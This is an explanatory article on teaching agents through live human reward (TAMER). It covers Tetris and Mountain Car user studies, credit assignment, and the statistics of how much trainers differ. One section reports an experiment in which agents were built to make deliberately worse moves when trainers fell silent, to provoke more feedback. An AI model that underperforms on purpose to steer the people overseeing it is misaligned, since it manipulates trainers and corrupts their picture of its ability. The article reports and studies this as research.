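# How Much Non-Expert Trainers Differ When They Teach Agents by Live Reward

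## Teaching an agent by pressing reward keys

Interactive shaping is a way to teach a computer program, called an agent, through approval and disapproval. A person, called a trainer, watches the agent play a game or steer a robot and presses one key when it does something good and another when it does something bad. The agent learns to repeat the behavior the trainer approved. The key presses, including those that punish, are called live reward and arrive while the agent is still acting. Trainers write no code and need not be able to do the task themselves, as long as they can tell good play from bad. People with no special knowledge of machine learning can therefore teach an agent in about fifteen minutes, and researchers have repeatedly asked them to since 2008. The resulting agents differ greatly. When two people teach identical copies of one Tetris program, one agent may clear hundreds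 of lines a game and the other none.

In Tetris, shapes made of four blocks fall into a well, and a row disappears once blocks fill it. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had trainers watch an ordinary Tetris screen while an agent decided where each piece went. According to the instructions published with the paper, trainers could judge each placement while the next piece was falling. They pressed "p" to approve or "n" to disapprove, and pressing a key several times made the feedback stronger. They could also give no feedback. After practising, trainers got two hints on strategy. The first was to punish anything that was part of a habit they disliked. The second was that if the agent never did what they wanted, they should punish more and reward less until it did, then reward that move heavily. Trainers were not told how the program worked.

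An agent taught this way doesn't receive the game's score, whereas an ordinary reinforcement-learning program learns to increase a numerical reward that a programmer has built into the task. The agent starts by placing pieces at random and learns which moves are good or bad only from a person pressing two keys. Two copies of the program therefore begin to behave differently as soon as their trainers press the keys at different moments or for different reasons.

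The idea comes from animal training, in which trainers first pair the sound of a clicker with a reward and then use the click as the reward. By 2002, two groups had applied this technique to robotic and simulated dogs. Other early agents took reward from ordinary users. Cobot, a software character in the virtual world LambdaMOO, adapted to the people it met there. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal studied how people with no training taught a simulated robot in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006).

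### What one key press does

Knox and Stone (2008) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), the algorithm on which several of the later user studies build. TAMER is built around Ĥ(s, a), the agent's prediction of the reward that this particular trainer would give for action a in situation s. Ĥ is an estimate of H, the trainer's real pattern of approval, which nobody can observe directly.

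The agent works in time steps, each of which is one decision; in Tetris a time step is the placement of one piece. On every step it runs through the same loop:

1. It adds up the key presses since the last step into a single number, h, positive for approval and negative for disapproval.
2. If h is not zero, it compares h with the reward it had predicted for the action under judgement, and shifts its predictions a little towards h.
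3. If h is zero, it changes nothing.
4. It predicts the reward for every action now open to it and takes the one with the highest prediction, the greedy action.

In the 2008 version, Ĥ is a weighted sum of the changes a placement makes to 22 features of the Tetris board, such as the height of each column and the number of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them). After a press, the program adds to each weight the step size times the error times the change in that weight's feature, where the error is h minus the predicted reward.

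In an invented example with only two features, the weight on holes is −0.165 and the weight on the height of the tallest column is −0.17. The agent places a piece that makes two new holes and raises the tallest column by one row, so its predicted reward is 2 × (−0.165) + 1 × (−0.17) = −0.50. The trainer dislikes the move and presses "n" twice, which gives h = −2 and an error of −1.50. With a step size of 0.01, the weight on holes changes by 0.01 × (−1.50) × 2 = −0.03, to −0.195. The weight on height changes by half as much, to −0.185.

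Suppose that the next piece fits in two places. The first makes a hole and leaves the tallest column alone, while the second makes no hole but adds a row to the tallest column. Before the two presses, the agent predicted −0.165 for the first placement and −0.17 for the second, so it would have made the hole. Now it predicts −0.195 and −0.185, so it adds to the tallest column instead. The trainer has given no feedback on either of these placements. Feedback on one move carries over to every move that shares its features, which is how a person can teach a game with more than 2²⁰⁰ possible boards in a few minutes. Wrong feedback carries over in the same way. A single mistake does little harm at such a small step size, but one that the trainer keeps making becomes part of the agent's play.

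A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest predicted reward, so the trainer also controls its exploration. The agent doesn't try random moves to see what happens, and Knox and Stone found that it rarely needs to. It drops a habit when the trainer has punished that action often enough for its predicted reward to fall below another action's. This works only if the trainer notices the bad habit and knows that a better action exists, because the agent has no other way to find out.

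The agent does not update when the trainer presses nothing, because silence is ambiguous. The trainer may have looked away, or may have stopped for good because the agent already plays well enough. In either case, Knox and Stone wanted the agent to keep using what it had learned. Delayed feedback matters a little even in slow games. By the time a trainer punishes a Tetris placement, the agent has already committed the next piece, so it can repeat a bad move once before the punishment takes effect.

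Standard reinforcement learning adds up all the reward that may follow an action, with distant reward counting for less. A TAMER agent also differs in that it learns only from the reward for the action itself, on the assumption that the trainer has already thought ahead. For example, a person who sees that a placement will cause trouble ten pieces later punishes it at once. This assumption makes learning fast, since each press directly labels a recent action. However, the trainer has to indicate which action is right in each kind of situation and cannot just wait and reward a good outcome. Knox and Stone (2014) later built a learner that values future reward.

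In other respects TAMER is close to familiar algorithms. Knox and Stone list the edits that turn Sarsa(λ), a textbook reinforcement-learning method, into TAMER: ignore future reward, always take the greedy action, replace the task's reward with the trainer's key presses, skip the update when there are no presses, remove the memory of earlier actions, and consider a step size of 0.01 or less. Later versions replace the weighted sum with a neural network and learn from images. One is Deep TAMER, the subject of Machine Design's *Good Robot, Bad Robot* (2018). Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that deep networks took learning agents in general from small problems to raw game screens.

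### When the agent acts faster than a person can react

The Tetris agent makes less than one decision a second, so there is little doubt which placement a key press refers to. In Mountain Car, another standard test, a simulated car sits in a dip between two steep hills and has to rock back and forth until it has the momentum to climb out. The agent chooses about every 150 milliseconds whether to accelerate left, accelerate right or coast. Nobody can judge those choices one by one, because the agent makes several more in the time a trainer takes to see something, decide that it was good and press the key.

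Knox and Stone handle this by splitting the credit for a press among the recent steps. Each step's share is the probability that the trainer was responding to that step, calculated from an assumption about reaction time. For Mountain Car they assumed that the delay always falls between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, with every value in that range equally likely. The lower limit is based on psychological measurements of how fast people respond to what they see.

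When a press lands exactly at the end of a 150 ms step, that step gets no credit because it began too recently for anyone to have reacted to it. Credit goes to steps in the 400 ms window from 600 to 200 ms before the press. The previous step ran from 300 to 150 ms before the press, so 100 ms of it falls inside the window and its share is 100/400 = 0.25. The two steps before that fall entirely inside the window and get 150/400 = 0.375 each. The agent then multiplies the features of each step by its share, adds them up and updates its weights as if one blended action had earned the reward.

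| Time before the press | Credit if delay is 0.2–0.6 s | Credit if delay is 0.2–0.8 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0–150 ms | 0 | 0 |
| 150–300 ms | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 300–450 ms | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 450–600 ms | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 600–750 ms | 0 | 0.25 |
| 750–900 ms | 0 | 0.08 |

The first model doesn't cover a trainer who takes 0.7 seconds to respond. The action they had in mind gets no credit, and all of the reward goes to the three steps after it. This is often harmless because the car has been accelerating the same way for a full second, so the neighbouring steps are all alike, but it does damage when the car changes direction. If the car switched from left to right 0.6 seconds before the press, the trainer means to reward the last leftward push, but the agent raises its prediction for accelerating right. These switches matter more than anything else in Mountain Car. Knox and Stone asked trainers to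 drive the car themselves first, to learn precisely when it should turn.

A wider window works better for slow trainers but worse for quick ones. Knox, Stone and Breazeal, in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, used a window of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds for a robot named Nexi, and the last column of the table applies it to the steps of Mountain Car. The action the slow trainer meant to reward now gets a quarter of the credit, but for someone who reacts in a quarter of a second, the right step's share drops from 0.25 to 0.17. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, suggested fitting the delay curve to each person by timing them on a visual search task, but they had not tested the idea.

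A robot's delay in moving, as well as the trainer's reaction time, can cause reward to go to the wrong action. Nexi took a moment to start moving after it had switched to a new action, so the program could count an action as started before the trainer saw any movement. The team made each action last longer, 2.5 seconds for a turn and 1.5 seconds for anything else, so that a person could see what they were judging. The only trainer in that study was Knox himself, an expert on the algorithm.

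### Where trainers can differ

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) simulated a human observer to test learning algorithms, and gave it five properties they called binary, delay, stochasticity, unsustainability and natural reaction. Real trainers can differ in at least six ways, each of which changes what a TAMER agent learns.

- Delay. Besides reacting slowly, people can press too early. Knox and colleagues conjectured that trainers also reward what they expect the agent to do next, as a dog's owner shouts "No!" when the dog merely stares at a cupcake. TAMER credits every press to the past.
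- Feedback frequency, the share of time steps on which the trainer gives any reward or punishment. A trainer who responds to nine placements in ten supplies three times as many examples as one who responds to three in ten, though the extra examples help only if they are right.
- Accuracy. A trainer can misjudge the play, hit the wrong key, or judge the piece that is still falling when the program is listening for a verdict on the last one.
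- The balance of reward and punishment. In two Tetris experiments, Knox, Glass and colleagues, in *How humans teach agents*, found that students gave more reward than punishment, measured by total strength. For a greedy agent the two do different jobs, since reward confirms the action it already prefers and punishment is what makes it try another.
- The meaning of silence. One trainer stays silent because the move was fine, another because it was not good enough to deserve a reward, and a third has stopped paying attention. TAMER treats all three alike, and so loses whatever the first two meant to convey.
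- When they stop. Some people quit once the agent looks decent, and others keep correcting it. In the Mountain Car instructions, Knox and Stone warned trainers that merely getting the car to the goal was not good enough.

Trainers may also change their standards during a session. A dog trainer at first rewards the dog for walking up to the wall, and later only for touching it. Knox and colleagues expected people to train agents the same way, so that a placement that earns approval in the first minute earns nothing, or punishment, in the tenth. They did not test this directly, but it was part of why they wanted learning methods that give recent feedback more weight than old feedback, so that the agent can follow a trainer who becomes stricter. Trainers also differ in how much stricter they become and how soon.

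### How researchers score a trainer

Knox and colleagues saved each student's reward model after every 80 placements, froze it, and let the agent play 20 games without a trainer, always taking the greedy action. The mean number of lines cleared per game, called offline performance, measures how good a policy (the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation) the trainer had produced by that point. It allows a fair comparison between people who have trained for the same number of placements. The number of lines cleared during training is a poor measure because the agent changes with every press, and because Tetris deals its pieces at random, so one long game may be luck.

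The 20 games remove luck from the testing but not from the training. All the weights start at zero, so the agent breaks ties between moves at random, and the pieces that fall in the first minutes determine which mistakes the trainer can correct. When each person trains only one agent, the spread in offline scores reflects differences between sessions as well as between people. Separating the two requires the same people to train more than once.

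Averages can also hide how much trainers differ. If five of ten trainers produce agents that clear 200 lines a game and the other five produce agents that clear none, the mean is 100 lines, which is far from any agent's score. Ten trainers whose agents all clear 100 lines have the same mean. If better instructions raised both means to 120, everyone in the second group might have improved by a fifth, while in the first group a single trainer might have gone from failure to success and the other nine stayed the same. The Tetris scores that Knox and colleagues collected from students look much more like the first group.

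## The first lay trainers of Tetris and Mountain Car, 2009

In the 2009 study, nine people trained Tetris agents and nineteen trained Mountain Car agents. Knox and Stone mainly wanted to show that lay people can use TAMER and that it learns in fewer games than programs that work from the task's own score, so they mostly published group averages. The paper gives only a few details from which to infer how much the trainers differed: one very long Tetris game, a split of the Mountain Car trainers into best and worst, a comparison of technical and non-technical people, and the instructions each group got.

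### Nine people teach Tetris

Each Tetris trainer did two practice runs before the third, which the researchers reported. By the third game of that run, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game. The paper compares this with four programs that learn Tetris from the game's score. The quickest cleared 5 lines at the same point and needed 120 games to reach its peak of 50. The other three learned almost nothing in their first hundred games but kept improving for thousands, and the strongest, a genetic algorithm, ended at 586,103 lines per game. The human-trained agents improved much faster at the start but did not come close to that final level.

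Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they did not think they could make the agent play any better. Most agents therefore played with a fixed policy from the sixth game on, and Knox and Stone attribute the later swings in the average to the random order of the pieces. The largest swing came in game 9, when one agent cleared 809 lines. That agent's game alone adds about 90 lines to the nine-trainer average, which is more than the entire average at game 3.

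Random pieces probably do not fully explain the 809-line score. Suppose that all nine agents were equally good, averaging 66 lines, and that a fixed policy has about the same small risk of losing at every placement. Scores would then follow an exponential distribution, and an agent would clear 809 lines or more about once in 215,000 games. An agent that averages 300 lines would do so about once in fifteen. This model of Tetris is crude, but the two figures differ so much that the 809-line agent was very likely several times better than the typical one. If it already averaged 300 lines by game 3, the other eight agents averaged only about 37.

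The early stopping also limits the evidence for the paper's claim that TAMER does not "unlearn", meaning that its play does not collapse after a peak, as the play of some other programs does. The researchers note that this evidence comes from training by one of the authors, since the recruited trainers usually stopped once they were satisfied with the agent's play. Nobody knows what the weaker agents would have done if their trainers had kept going.

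### Nineteen people teach a car

Each Mountain Car trainer taught three agents for 20 episodes each. An episode is one trip from the dip to the goal. Knox and Stone treated the first run as practice and pooled the second and third. An agent loses one point for every time step it takes, so a score of −150 means the car took 150 steps. Unlike offline performance, this score is measured during training and includes the early episodes in which the car is still rolling around at the bottom.

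The researchers compared the human-trained agents with Sarsa(λ), which learned from the lost points with no human help. They tuned Sarsa(λ) by changing one setting at a time, for fifty rounds or more, and kept two versions. Sarsa-3 had the settings that did best over the first three episodes, and Sarsa-20 had those that did best over the first twenty. On average, the human-trained agents beat Sarsa-3 throughout. They beat Sarsa-20 for the first five episodes, after which the two were about level. They also needed fewer steps in total than either version.

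The researchers then ranked the nineteen trainers and plotted the top five and the bottom five separately. Agents taught by the top five consistently beat both versions of Sarsa, while those taught by the bottom five did somewhat worse than Sarsa-20.

That spread is modest compared with Tetris, where one game reached 809 lines, and the task is part of the reason. The car's engine is weak, so even perfect driving takes some minimum number of steps. In a follow-up, *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) ran Sarsa for 1,000 episodes. Over the last hundred, it averaged about 99 or 103 steps per trip, depending on how they initialised it. When a decent trainer's agent is already near the minimum, an excellent trainer's agent can't do much better. Tetris has no such limit, since a good enough agent can keep clearing lines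 for a very long time.

### What a ranking of trainers can show

Even if all nineteen Mountain Car trainers were equally skilled and their scores differed only by luck, the best five would still outscore the worst five. Luck could come from the car's random starting points, for example, or the order in which the agent made its mistakes. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best five would on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean and the worst five about 1.2 below it, for an expected gap of about 2.4 standard deviations.

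If the scores differed only by skill, the expected gap would still be 2.4 standard deviations. The gap depends on the number of people ranked and the shape of the curve, and skill and luck can produce the same curve. So the distance between the two lines in the plot, however large it looks, isn't evidence for either explanation.

The comparison with Sarsa has a related problem, because Knox and Stone compared a selected group of people with Sarsa's average performance. Sarsa's runs also vary, because the car starts from random places and the program tries some random actions. The best five of nineteen Sarsa agents would therefore beat the Sarsa average, and the worst five would fall below it. The average over all nineteen trainers avoids this problem, and it supports the narrower claim that a typical human-trained agent learns faster than Sarsa at first and then performs about as well.

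The researchers ranked people on all three of their runs, including the practice run, so the plot at least partly shows the same scores they used to group people. This makes the best trainers look better and the worst look worse than they would in a new session.

### How a second run separates skill from luck

Because every Mountain Car trainer taught several agents, the researchers had the data for a better comparison of trainers. The simplest method is to rank the trainers on run 2 alone and then check the same people's scores in run 3. Luck in one session does not carry over to the next, so if luck alone produced the ranking, the top five and bottom five from run 2 should both score about average in run 3. If trainers really differ, part of the gap between the two groups will remain.

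If each score is the sum of the average, a lasting effect of the trainer, and the luck of that session, the expected gap between trainers in run 3 is ρ times their gap in run 2. Here ρ is the correlation between a trainer's scores in the two runs, which equals the variance of the lasting effect divided by the total variance. The table shows an invented case in which the scores in each run have a standard deviation of 20 steps.

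| ρ | Gap between best and worst five in run 2 | Gap between the same people in run 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all luck) | 47 steps | 0 steps |
| 0.25 | 47 steps | 12 steps |
| 0.5 | 47 steps | 24 steps |
| 1 (no luck) | 47 steps | 47 steps |

Nineteen people give only a rough answer. If the measured correlation were 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.78, which covers almost everything from mostly luck to mostly skill. Trainers also improve, and in the Mountain Car email the experimenter told them to expect to get better from one run to the next. If some improve faster than others, the order changes for a reason other than luck, and ρ comes out too low as a measure of how much people differ. But ρ counts anything that stays with a person, including which set of instructions they received, as a lasting difference.

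The paper pools runs 2 and 3 and gives no scores for individual people. Knox's 2012 dissertation, *Learning from human-generated reward*, would be the natural place for a comparison between runs by the same person, but its abstract does not mention one. The abstract describes two psychological studies of trainers. In one, the researchers changed the role that trainers thought they had, and in the other, the agent misbehaved on purpose at certain times.

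In a follow-up, Knox and Stone took the frozen reward models from two of the nineteen trainers, the best one and one near the middle, and tested each over hundreds of new episodes, both alone and combined with Sarsa in eight ways. Over 500 episodes, four of the eight combinations earned more than the middling model alone, and only two earned more than the best model alone. The best model therefore seems to have been good, and its trainer's rank probably did not come from easy starting points. The training itself could still have been lucky, since each model came from a single session. A year later, Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, described the same two people as trainers of "expert and average" ability. That may be accurate, but one session each is weak evidence of a person's ability.

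That 2011 study's design suits the question of how much trainers differ, though the team used it to compare algorithms. Two of the co-authors each trained 60 agents, ten for every combination of method and starting time, and agents with the same starting time all faced the same sequence of starting positions. The results under the two trainers were qualitatively identical. In one session, though, the trainer could not get the car to the goal within 2,500 time steps, and the team dropped that session from the results. Either a practised trainer can have a very bad session or the method under test in that session was fragile. Both trainers were experts, so their agreement is little evidence of whether nineteen non-experts would agree.

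### Programmers and non-programmers

Knox and Stone report that the four Mountain Car trainers without a computer science background did as well as, or marginally better than, the fifteen who had one. They conclude that TAMER is accessible to people who know no computer science.

The result supports the conclusion that non-technical people can train working agents, because four of them did. It is much weaker evidence that background makes no difference. With groups of four and fifteen, the 95% confidence interval around the difference between their averages extends about 1.2 standard deviations either way, so a sample like this one would not rule out that non-technical trainers are generally a full standard deviation worse or better than the others.

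The numbers also don't quite match. The researchers write that at least a fourth of the trainers in each task did not know how to program, which would be at least five of the nineteen, but only four had no computer science background. Either at least one of the fifteen with that background could not program, or "a fourth" loosely described four out of nineteen.

For Tetris, the researchers plotted one curve for trainers with a background in AI and another for those with no technical background. They do not give the size of either group, but with nine trainers in all, both must be small. If the trainer of the 809-line agent belonged to a group of three, that one game added about 270 lines to the group's average for game 9. Because a single game can change the average that much, the curves are weak evidence about the effect of a technical education.

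### Two sets of instructions

The two kinds of Tetris trainer also got different instructions, which Knox and Stone published alongside the paper. An experimenter read one text aloud to people from outside computer science, while AI students and post-docs received a longer one by email. Both groups got the same keys and the same two strategy hints, but much else differed.

| | People outside computer science | AI students and post-docs |
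|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Read aloud, with the experimenter there to help | Email, for use at a department computer |
| Suggested practice | About 10 minutes, then as long as they liked | As little as 5 minutes, then as long as they liked |
| Stated aim | Show the agent which moves they approve | The same, plus the highest total over ten games |
| Prize | None mentioned | Russian vodka or a dinner for the best agent |
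| Setting up | Experimenter restarts the agent on request | Trainer starts and restarts the programs |

Some of these differences favoured the AI students. They had a prize to play for, and they knew that the experimenter would add up the lines from all ten games. The researchers write that they told trainers to aim for the highest score, but the instructions for non-technical trainers were only to let the Tetris player know which moves they approved and disapproved of. Someone who trained an agent to play tidily, without caring how long it survived, would have followed those instructions. According to the email, the competition was open to everyone who took part, including some people from outside computer science "who probably can't put up a fight". The text read aloud gave those people no indication that they were in it.

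Other differences favoured the non-technical trainers. They had someone in the room to answer questions and restart the program. The AI students had to keep a particular window on top of the screen, or their key presses would not reach the agent. The experimenter marked the warning about this with five asterisks, which suggests that people had already made the mistake. An AI student who missed the warning would have produced a poor agent for reasons unrelated to teaching.

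When the study compares technical with non-technical people, it also compares a prize with no prize, an explicit goal with a vague one, and email with live help. These effects may partly cancel out, so similar scores could hide a real difference in either direction. The prize may also have affected practice, because everyone could practise for as long as they wanted, the AI students knew that only their first real attempt was sure to count, and anyone who wanted to win had a reason to practise more. The researchers report two practice runs per trainer but not how long people spent on them. Later experiments with Pac-Man varied the instructions and held the rest constant.

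The AI students who trained Mountain Car agents also received their instructions by email, but this time an author was present to answer questions. They were asked to do more than the Tetris trainers. They had to drive the car themselves first, then speed the agent up after each run and watch 50 episodes to see whether the car ever got stuck. If it did, they slowed the agent down, punished the behavior, and watched another 50 episodes. Trainers who had taught the car a hidden flaw would normally find out before starting the next agent, which may be one reason why even the worst five were not far behind Sarsa-20.

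### How much the preparation mattered

Two years later, Knox, Taylor and Stone (2011) studied trainers with less preparation. In *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*, they asked 16 undergraduates in a first-semester computer science course to train agents in Mountain Car and in Cart Pole, where a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. Each student taught both by live reward and by demonstration, in which the student controlled the agent and it learned to imitate them. The students practised each method once before the recorded session.

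In Mountain Car, agents trained by live reward scored clearly worse in the 2011 sessions than the 2009 agents had. Knox and colleagues point out that in 2009 they had prepared people more and had announced high scores, to encourage competition and to show trainers what a good result looked like. The two studies also used different learning methods, since the 2011 agents predicted reward from the most similar past examples instead of a weighted sum of features, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preparation. The researchers still concluded that live reward needs more preparation than demonstration does, because most students already know how to control something on a screen from playing video games, whereas pressing keys to approve and disapprove is new to them.

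The order of the sessions gives some support for this. Students who taught by demonstration first did better when they moved on to live reward, and the two methods then came out almost equal. But a simulated coin toss decided the order, and few students taught by demonstration first. In Mountain Car, four of the thirteen students with complete data did so, and in Cart Pole, two of sixteen.

After eleven students had finished, the researchers began telling the rest to give feedback frequently. Scores for live reward then rose in both tasks, but so did scores for demonstration, even though the advice had nothing to do with demonstration. Perhaps the last five students were better at these tasks, or the experimenters had become better at explaining them. With so few students, the researchers did not test any of these differences for statistical significance.

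*Interactive Shaping of a Tetris Agent Using the TAMER Framework* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes a 2009 public demonstration in which visitors to the robotics exhibition at IJCAI, a large AI conference, trained Tetris agents with a handheld presentation remote and no practice runs. The agent was a better learner than the one in the experiments. It had 46 features instead of 21, including the depth of the wells between columns and the square of every other feature, so that it could learn to play differently on high and low boards. From informal experience, Knox and Stone estimate that a good trainer could get five to ten times as many lines from it as a similar trainer got from the original, but they give no estimate for poor trainers. In their subjective judgement, more than half of the visitors who trained an agent had it playing well on the first try. They don't describe how the other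 agents played.

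## Students teaching Tetris: most agents either succeeded or failed outright

In 2012, Knox and colleagues reported how many trainers' agents failed, which the 2009 papers did not. They ran two Tetris experiments with undergraduates at the University of Texas at Austin, the second with 79 students. After 720 placements, 47 of the 79 agents cleared more than 100 lines a game and 23 cleared between 0 and 1. Only 2 cleared between 5 and 20, and the other 7 cleared between 1 and 5 or between 20 and 100. The distribution is bimodal, meaning that most scores fall into two separate groups with few in between.

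Like the trainers at the 2009 robotics exhibition, the students all taught a TAMER learner with 46 features. The program counted at most four key presses per placement. The students had only a short practice period, whereas the 2009 trainers could practise for as long as they liked.

Going by the group sizes in the paper, the researchers left out of the 79 nine students who hardly responded and six who trained for fewer than 800 placements. An agent that gets almost no feedback stays close to random play, so the nine students' agents would probably have failed. Counting them would raise the share of failures from 29% to about 36%.

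### What an average hides

Of the 79 agents, 47 cleared more than 100 lines a game and at most nine scored between 1 and 100. The overall mean must therefore be at least 59, but a mean of 60 or 70 would describe almost no agent. If the 47 successful agents averaged 300 lines, the overall mean would be about 180, far too low for them and far too high for the agents that failed.

Tetris scores also have no upper limit. *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (2019), a review, lists learning programs with scores from about 30 lines to an average of 6,800. A single student whose agent cleared 5,000 lines would add 63 lines to the mean of all 79 but would not change the median, the middle agent's score, which is above 100.

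Luck in the test games can't explain the split. According to *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning*, Tetris scores vary so much that measuring an agent's average takes many games. Knox and colleagues tested each agent on 20. Suppose a fixed policy's scores follow the exponential distribution used above for the 809-line game. An agent that truly averages 100 lines would then have a 20-game average between about 60 and 150 in 95% of tests, and would almost never average 1.

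Another possible explanation is that Tetris exaggerates small differences in skill. Each piece adds four blocks to the board and each cleared row removes ten, so an agent has to clear 0.4 rows per piece to survive indefinitely. An agent that clears slightly fewer lasts much longer than one that clears far fewer. In a crude model, the game ends when 100 of the board's 200 squares are filled. An agent that clears r rows per piece then lasts 100/(4 − 10r) pieces and clears 100r/(4 − 10r) rows. The table converts the published scores into r.

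| Lines per game | Agents | Rows cleared per piece in the crude model |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 23 | 0–0.04 |
| 5–20 | 2 | 0.13–0.27 |
| Over 100 | 47 | 0.36–0.40 |
| In the gaps (1–5 or 20–100) | 7 | 0.04–0.13 or 0.27–0.36 |

If skill per piece were spread evenly from 0 to 0.4, a third of the agents, about 26, would have scored between 5 and 20 lines, but only 2 did. The top and bottom rows of the scale cover less than a fifth of the skill range yet hold 70 of the 79 agents. So the agents' play itself seems to have differed sharply, not just their scores. The model overestimates the scores of middling agents, though, because rows become harder to clear once a stack gets high and uneven, and an agent that falls behind tends to lose quickly. That would reduce the number of middle scores somewhat even if skill were evenly spread.

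### Teaching compared with critiquing

The first experiment, with 57 students, tested whether it matters that trainers know they are teaching. Most of the 2009 Tetris trainers had stopped giving feedback once they were satisfied with the agent's play. Knox and colleagues mainly expected the students to do the same, and thought agents might learn more from people who did not know they were teaching and so kept responding. But they also considered that people who know they are teaching might pay more attention.

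Twenty-seven students were told that the agent was learning from their feedback. The other 30 believed they were critiquing a recording of an agent that had already finished learning. In fact, both groups taught live agents. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback or in how well their agents played at any point over 720 placements.

A non-significant result does not show that two groups are alike, since a small or noisy experiment can also produce one. Dienes (2014) explains in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results* that a Bayes factor can tell these two situations apart. It is the probability of the observed data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Here one hypothesis is that the student's role makes no difference, and the other is that it makes a difference whose size could fall anywhere in a specified range.

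Knox and colleagues calculated Bayes factors of 4.67 for feedback frequency and 4.28 for performance, both in favour of no difference. The first means that the students' feedback frequencies were 4.67 times as probable if the role made no difference as if it made one. By a common convention, a factor above 3 is substantial evidence.

The factor alone does not give the odds that a hypothesis is true. The researchers write that the hypothesis of no difference is more than four times as probable as the alternative, but this holds only for someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand. Someone who had put the odds at three to one that the role matters should, after seeing the performance data, put them at about 1.4 to one that it does not.

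The result also depends on how large a difference the second hypothesis assumes. The researchers used a default setting that gives a difference an even chance of exceeding one standard deviation, so they tested mainly against large effects. With groups of 27 and 30, that setting cannot produce a factor above about 5, even with identical averages, so 4.67 and 4.28 are near the strongest evidence for no difference that this experiment could give. If the assumed differences were about 30% smaller, the same data would give factors of roughly 3.5 and 3.2, only just past the cut-off. The role could still have an effect of half a standard deviation in either direction.

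The performance result is weaker still because the calculation assumes that scores roughly follow a bell curve, and Tetris scores do not. Knox and colleagues did not publish the number of failures in this experiment. Suppose the role changed the share of failed agents from 20% to 40%, which would matter a great deal to anyone teaching one. A direct comparison of failure rates in groups this size would detect that change less than two times in five. The experiment is good evidence against a large effect on the average student, but weaker evidence that knowing one is a teacher does not change the risk of failure.

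### One changed phrase in the instructions

Students in the first experiment gave feedback on a high share of placements, so the researchers changed the instructions for the second to give feedback more room to vary. They had originally asked students to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move. In the second experiment, they asked students to press a key "if you feel it is necessary" to reward or punish the agent.

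Students gave feedback less often in the second experiment. The fair comparison is between the students in the first experiment who knew they were teaching and the group in the second whose agent worked in exactly the same way. The first experiment's wording asks students to judge every clearly good or bad move, while the second's lets them withhold a reward for a good move if they decide the agent doesn't need it. Since TAMER learns nothing from silence, withholding a reward gives the agent fewer examples to learn from.

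Students read the two wordings in separate experiments and were not randomly assigned to them, so other differences between the experiments could have contributed to the drop in feedback. Knox and colleagues had intended to lower feedback and treated the drop as confirmation that the change worked, without reporting a statistical test.

### Agents that play worse when the trainer goes quiet

In the second experiment, Knox and colleagues tried to get more feedback from trainers by deliberately making some agents choose worse moves. They call this misbehavior, after the popular idea that a child who misbehaves may be asking for attention. If an agent plays worse whenever its trainer stops giving feedback, the trainer might start again, which would give the agent more examples to learn from.

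The agent first measures how often the trainer has recently given feedback. It keeps two running totals, a and b, which start at zero. After each placement, it multiplies both by 0.2, then adds 1 to b, and adds 1 to a only if the trainer gave feedback. The frequency is a divided by b. The latest placement therefore has about 80% of the weight, the one before it 16%, and all earlier ones together 4%.

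| Trainer's response | a | b | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on every placement for some time | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Silence on the next placement | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.20 |
| Silence again | 0.05 | 1.25 | 0.04 |
| One press of either key | 1.01 | 1.25 | 0.81 |

The agent then ranks every possible placement of the next piece by predicted reward and picks out five: the best, the second best, the one a quarter of the way down, the middle one and the worst. It chooses one of these at random, and the lower the frequency, the more likely it is to choose a bad one.

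With a decay of 0.2, the agent reacts to almost every pause. By this measure, a student who responds to forty placements in a row and then skips one looks much like a student who has nearly given up. So when a student stays silent because a move was good, the agent becomes more likely to make a bad move next.

The researchers randomly assigned students to three groups:

- Greedy (19 students). The agent always took the greedy action, as TAMER agents normally do.
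- Reactive (30 students). The agent misbehaved more when its own trainer's feedback frequency fell.
- Yoked (30 students). Each student was paired with one in the reactive group, and the agent misbehaved according to the partner's feedback frequency.

Participants in a yoked control group get the same treatment as a partner but can't influence it. Unlike greedy agents, reactive agents make bad moves, and they make them after their own trainer goes silent. Yoked agents make bad moves on a similar schedule, but their trainers can't stop them by pressing a key. If reactive trainers gave more feedback than yoked ones, the likely reason would be that the bad moves followed their own silence, since both groups saw bad moves.

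The researchers predicted that the reactive group would give the most feedback and train the best agents, followed by the yoked group and then the greedy group. Across all 79 students, feedback frequency did not differ significantly between the groups. Contrary to the prediction, the greedy group's agents cleared more lines than those of the reactive group (p = 0.015) and the yoked group (p = 0.024), which did not differ significantly in performance. Every agent played greedily in the tests, so the agents that had misbehaved during training did worse because they had learned less, not because they were still making bad moves on purpose.

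### Counting the failures in each group

Knox and colleagues do not list the 23 failures by group, but a later analysis allows an estimate. They repeated the comparison with only the students whose agents consistently cleared more than 10 lines, a threshold they set in the valley between the two peaks. Of the 19 students in the greedy group, 16 met this threshold. If the other three students' agents were among the 23 that cleared 0 to 1 lines, the remaining 20 belonged to the 60 students with misbehaving agents. The failure rate would then have been 33% for those students and 16% for the greedy group.

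The experimenters' manipulation may therefore have caused part of the split between success and failure. With only 19 greedy agents, a gap this wide in failure rates would arise by chance about one time in seven, so the count alone is weak evidence. But the gap is consistent with the significant difference in performance, and it suggests that 29% overestimates how often students fail with an ordinary TAMER agent. Even with greedy agents, roughly one student in six did not get an agent past 10 lines.

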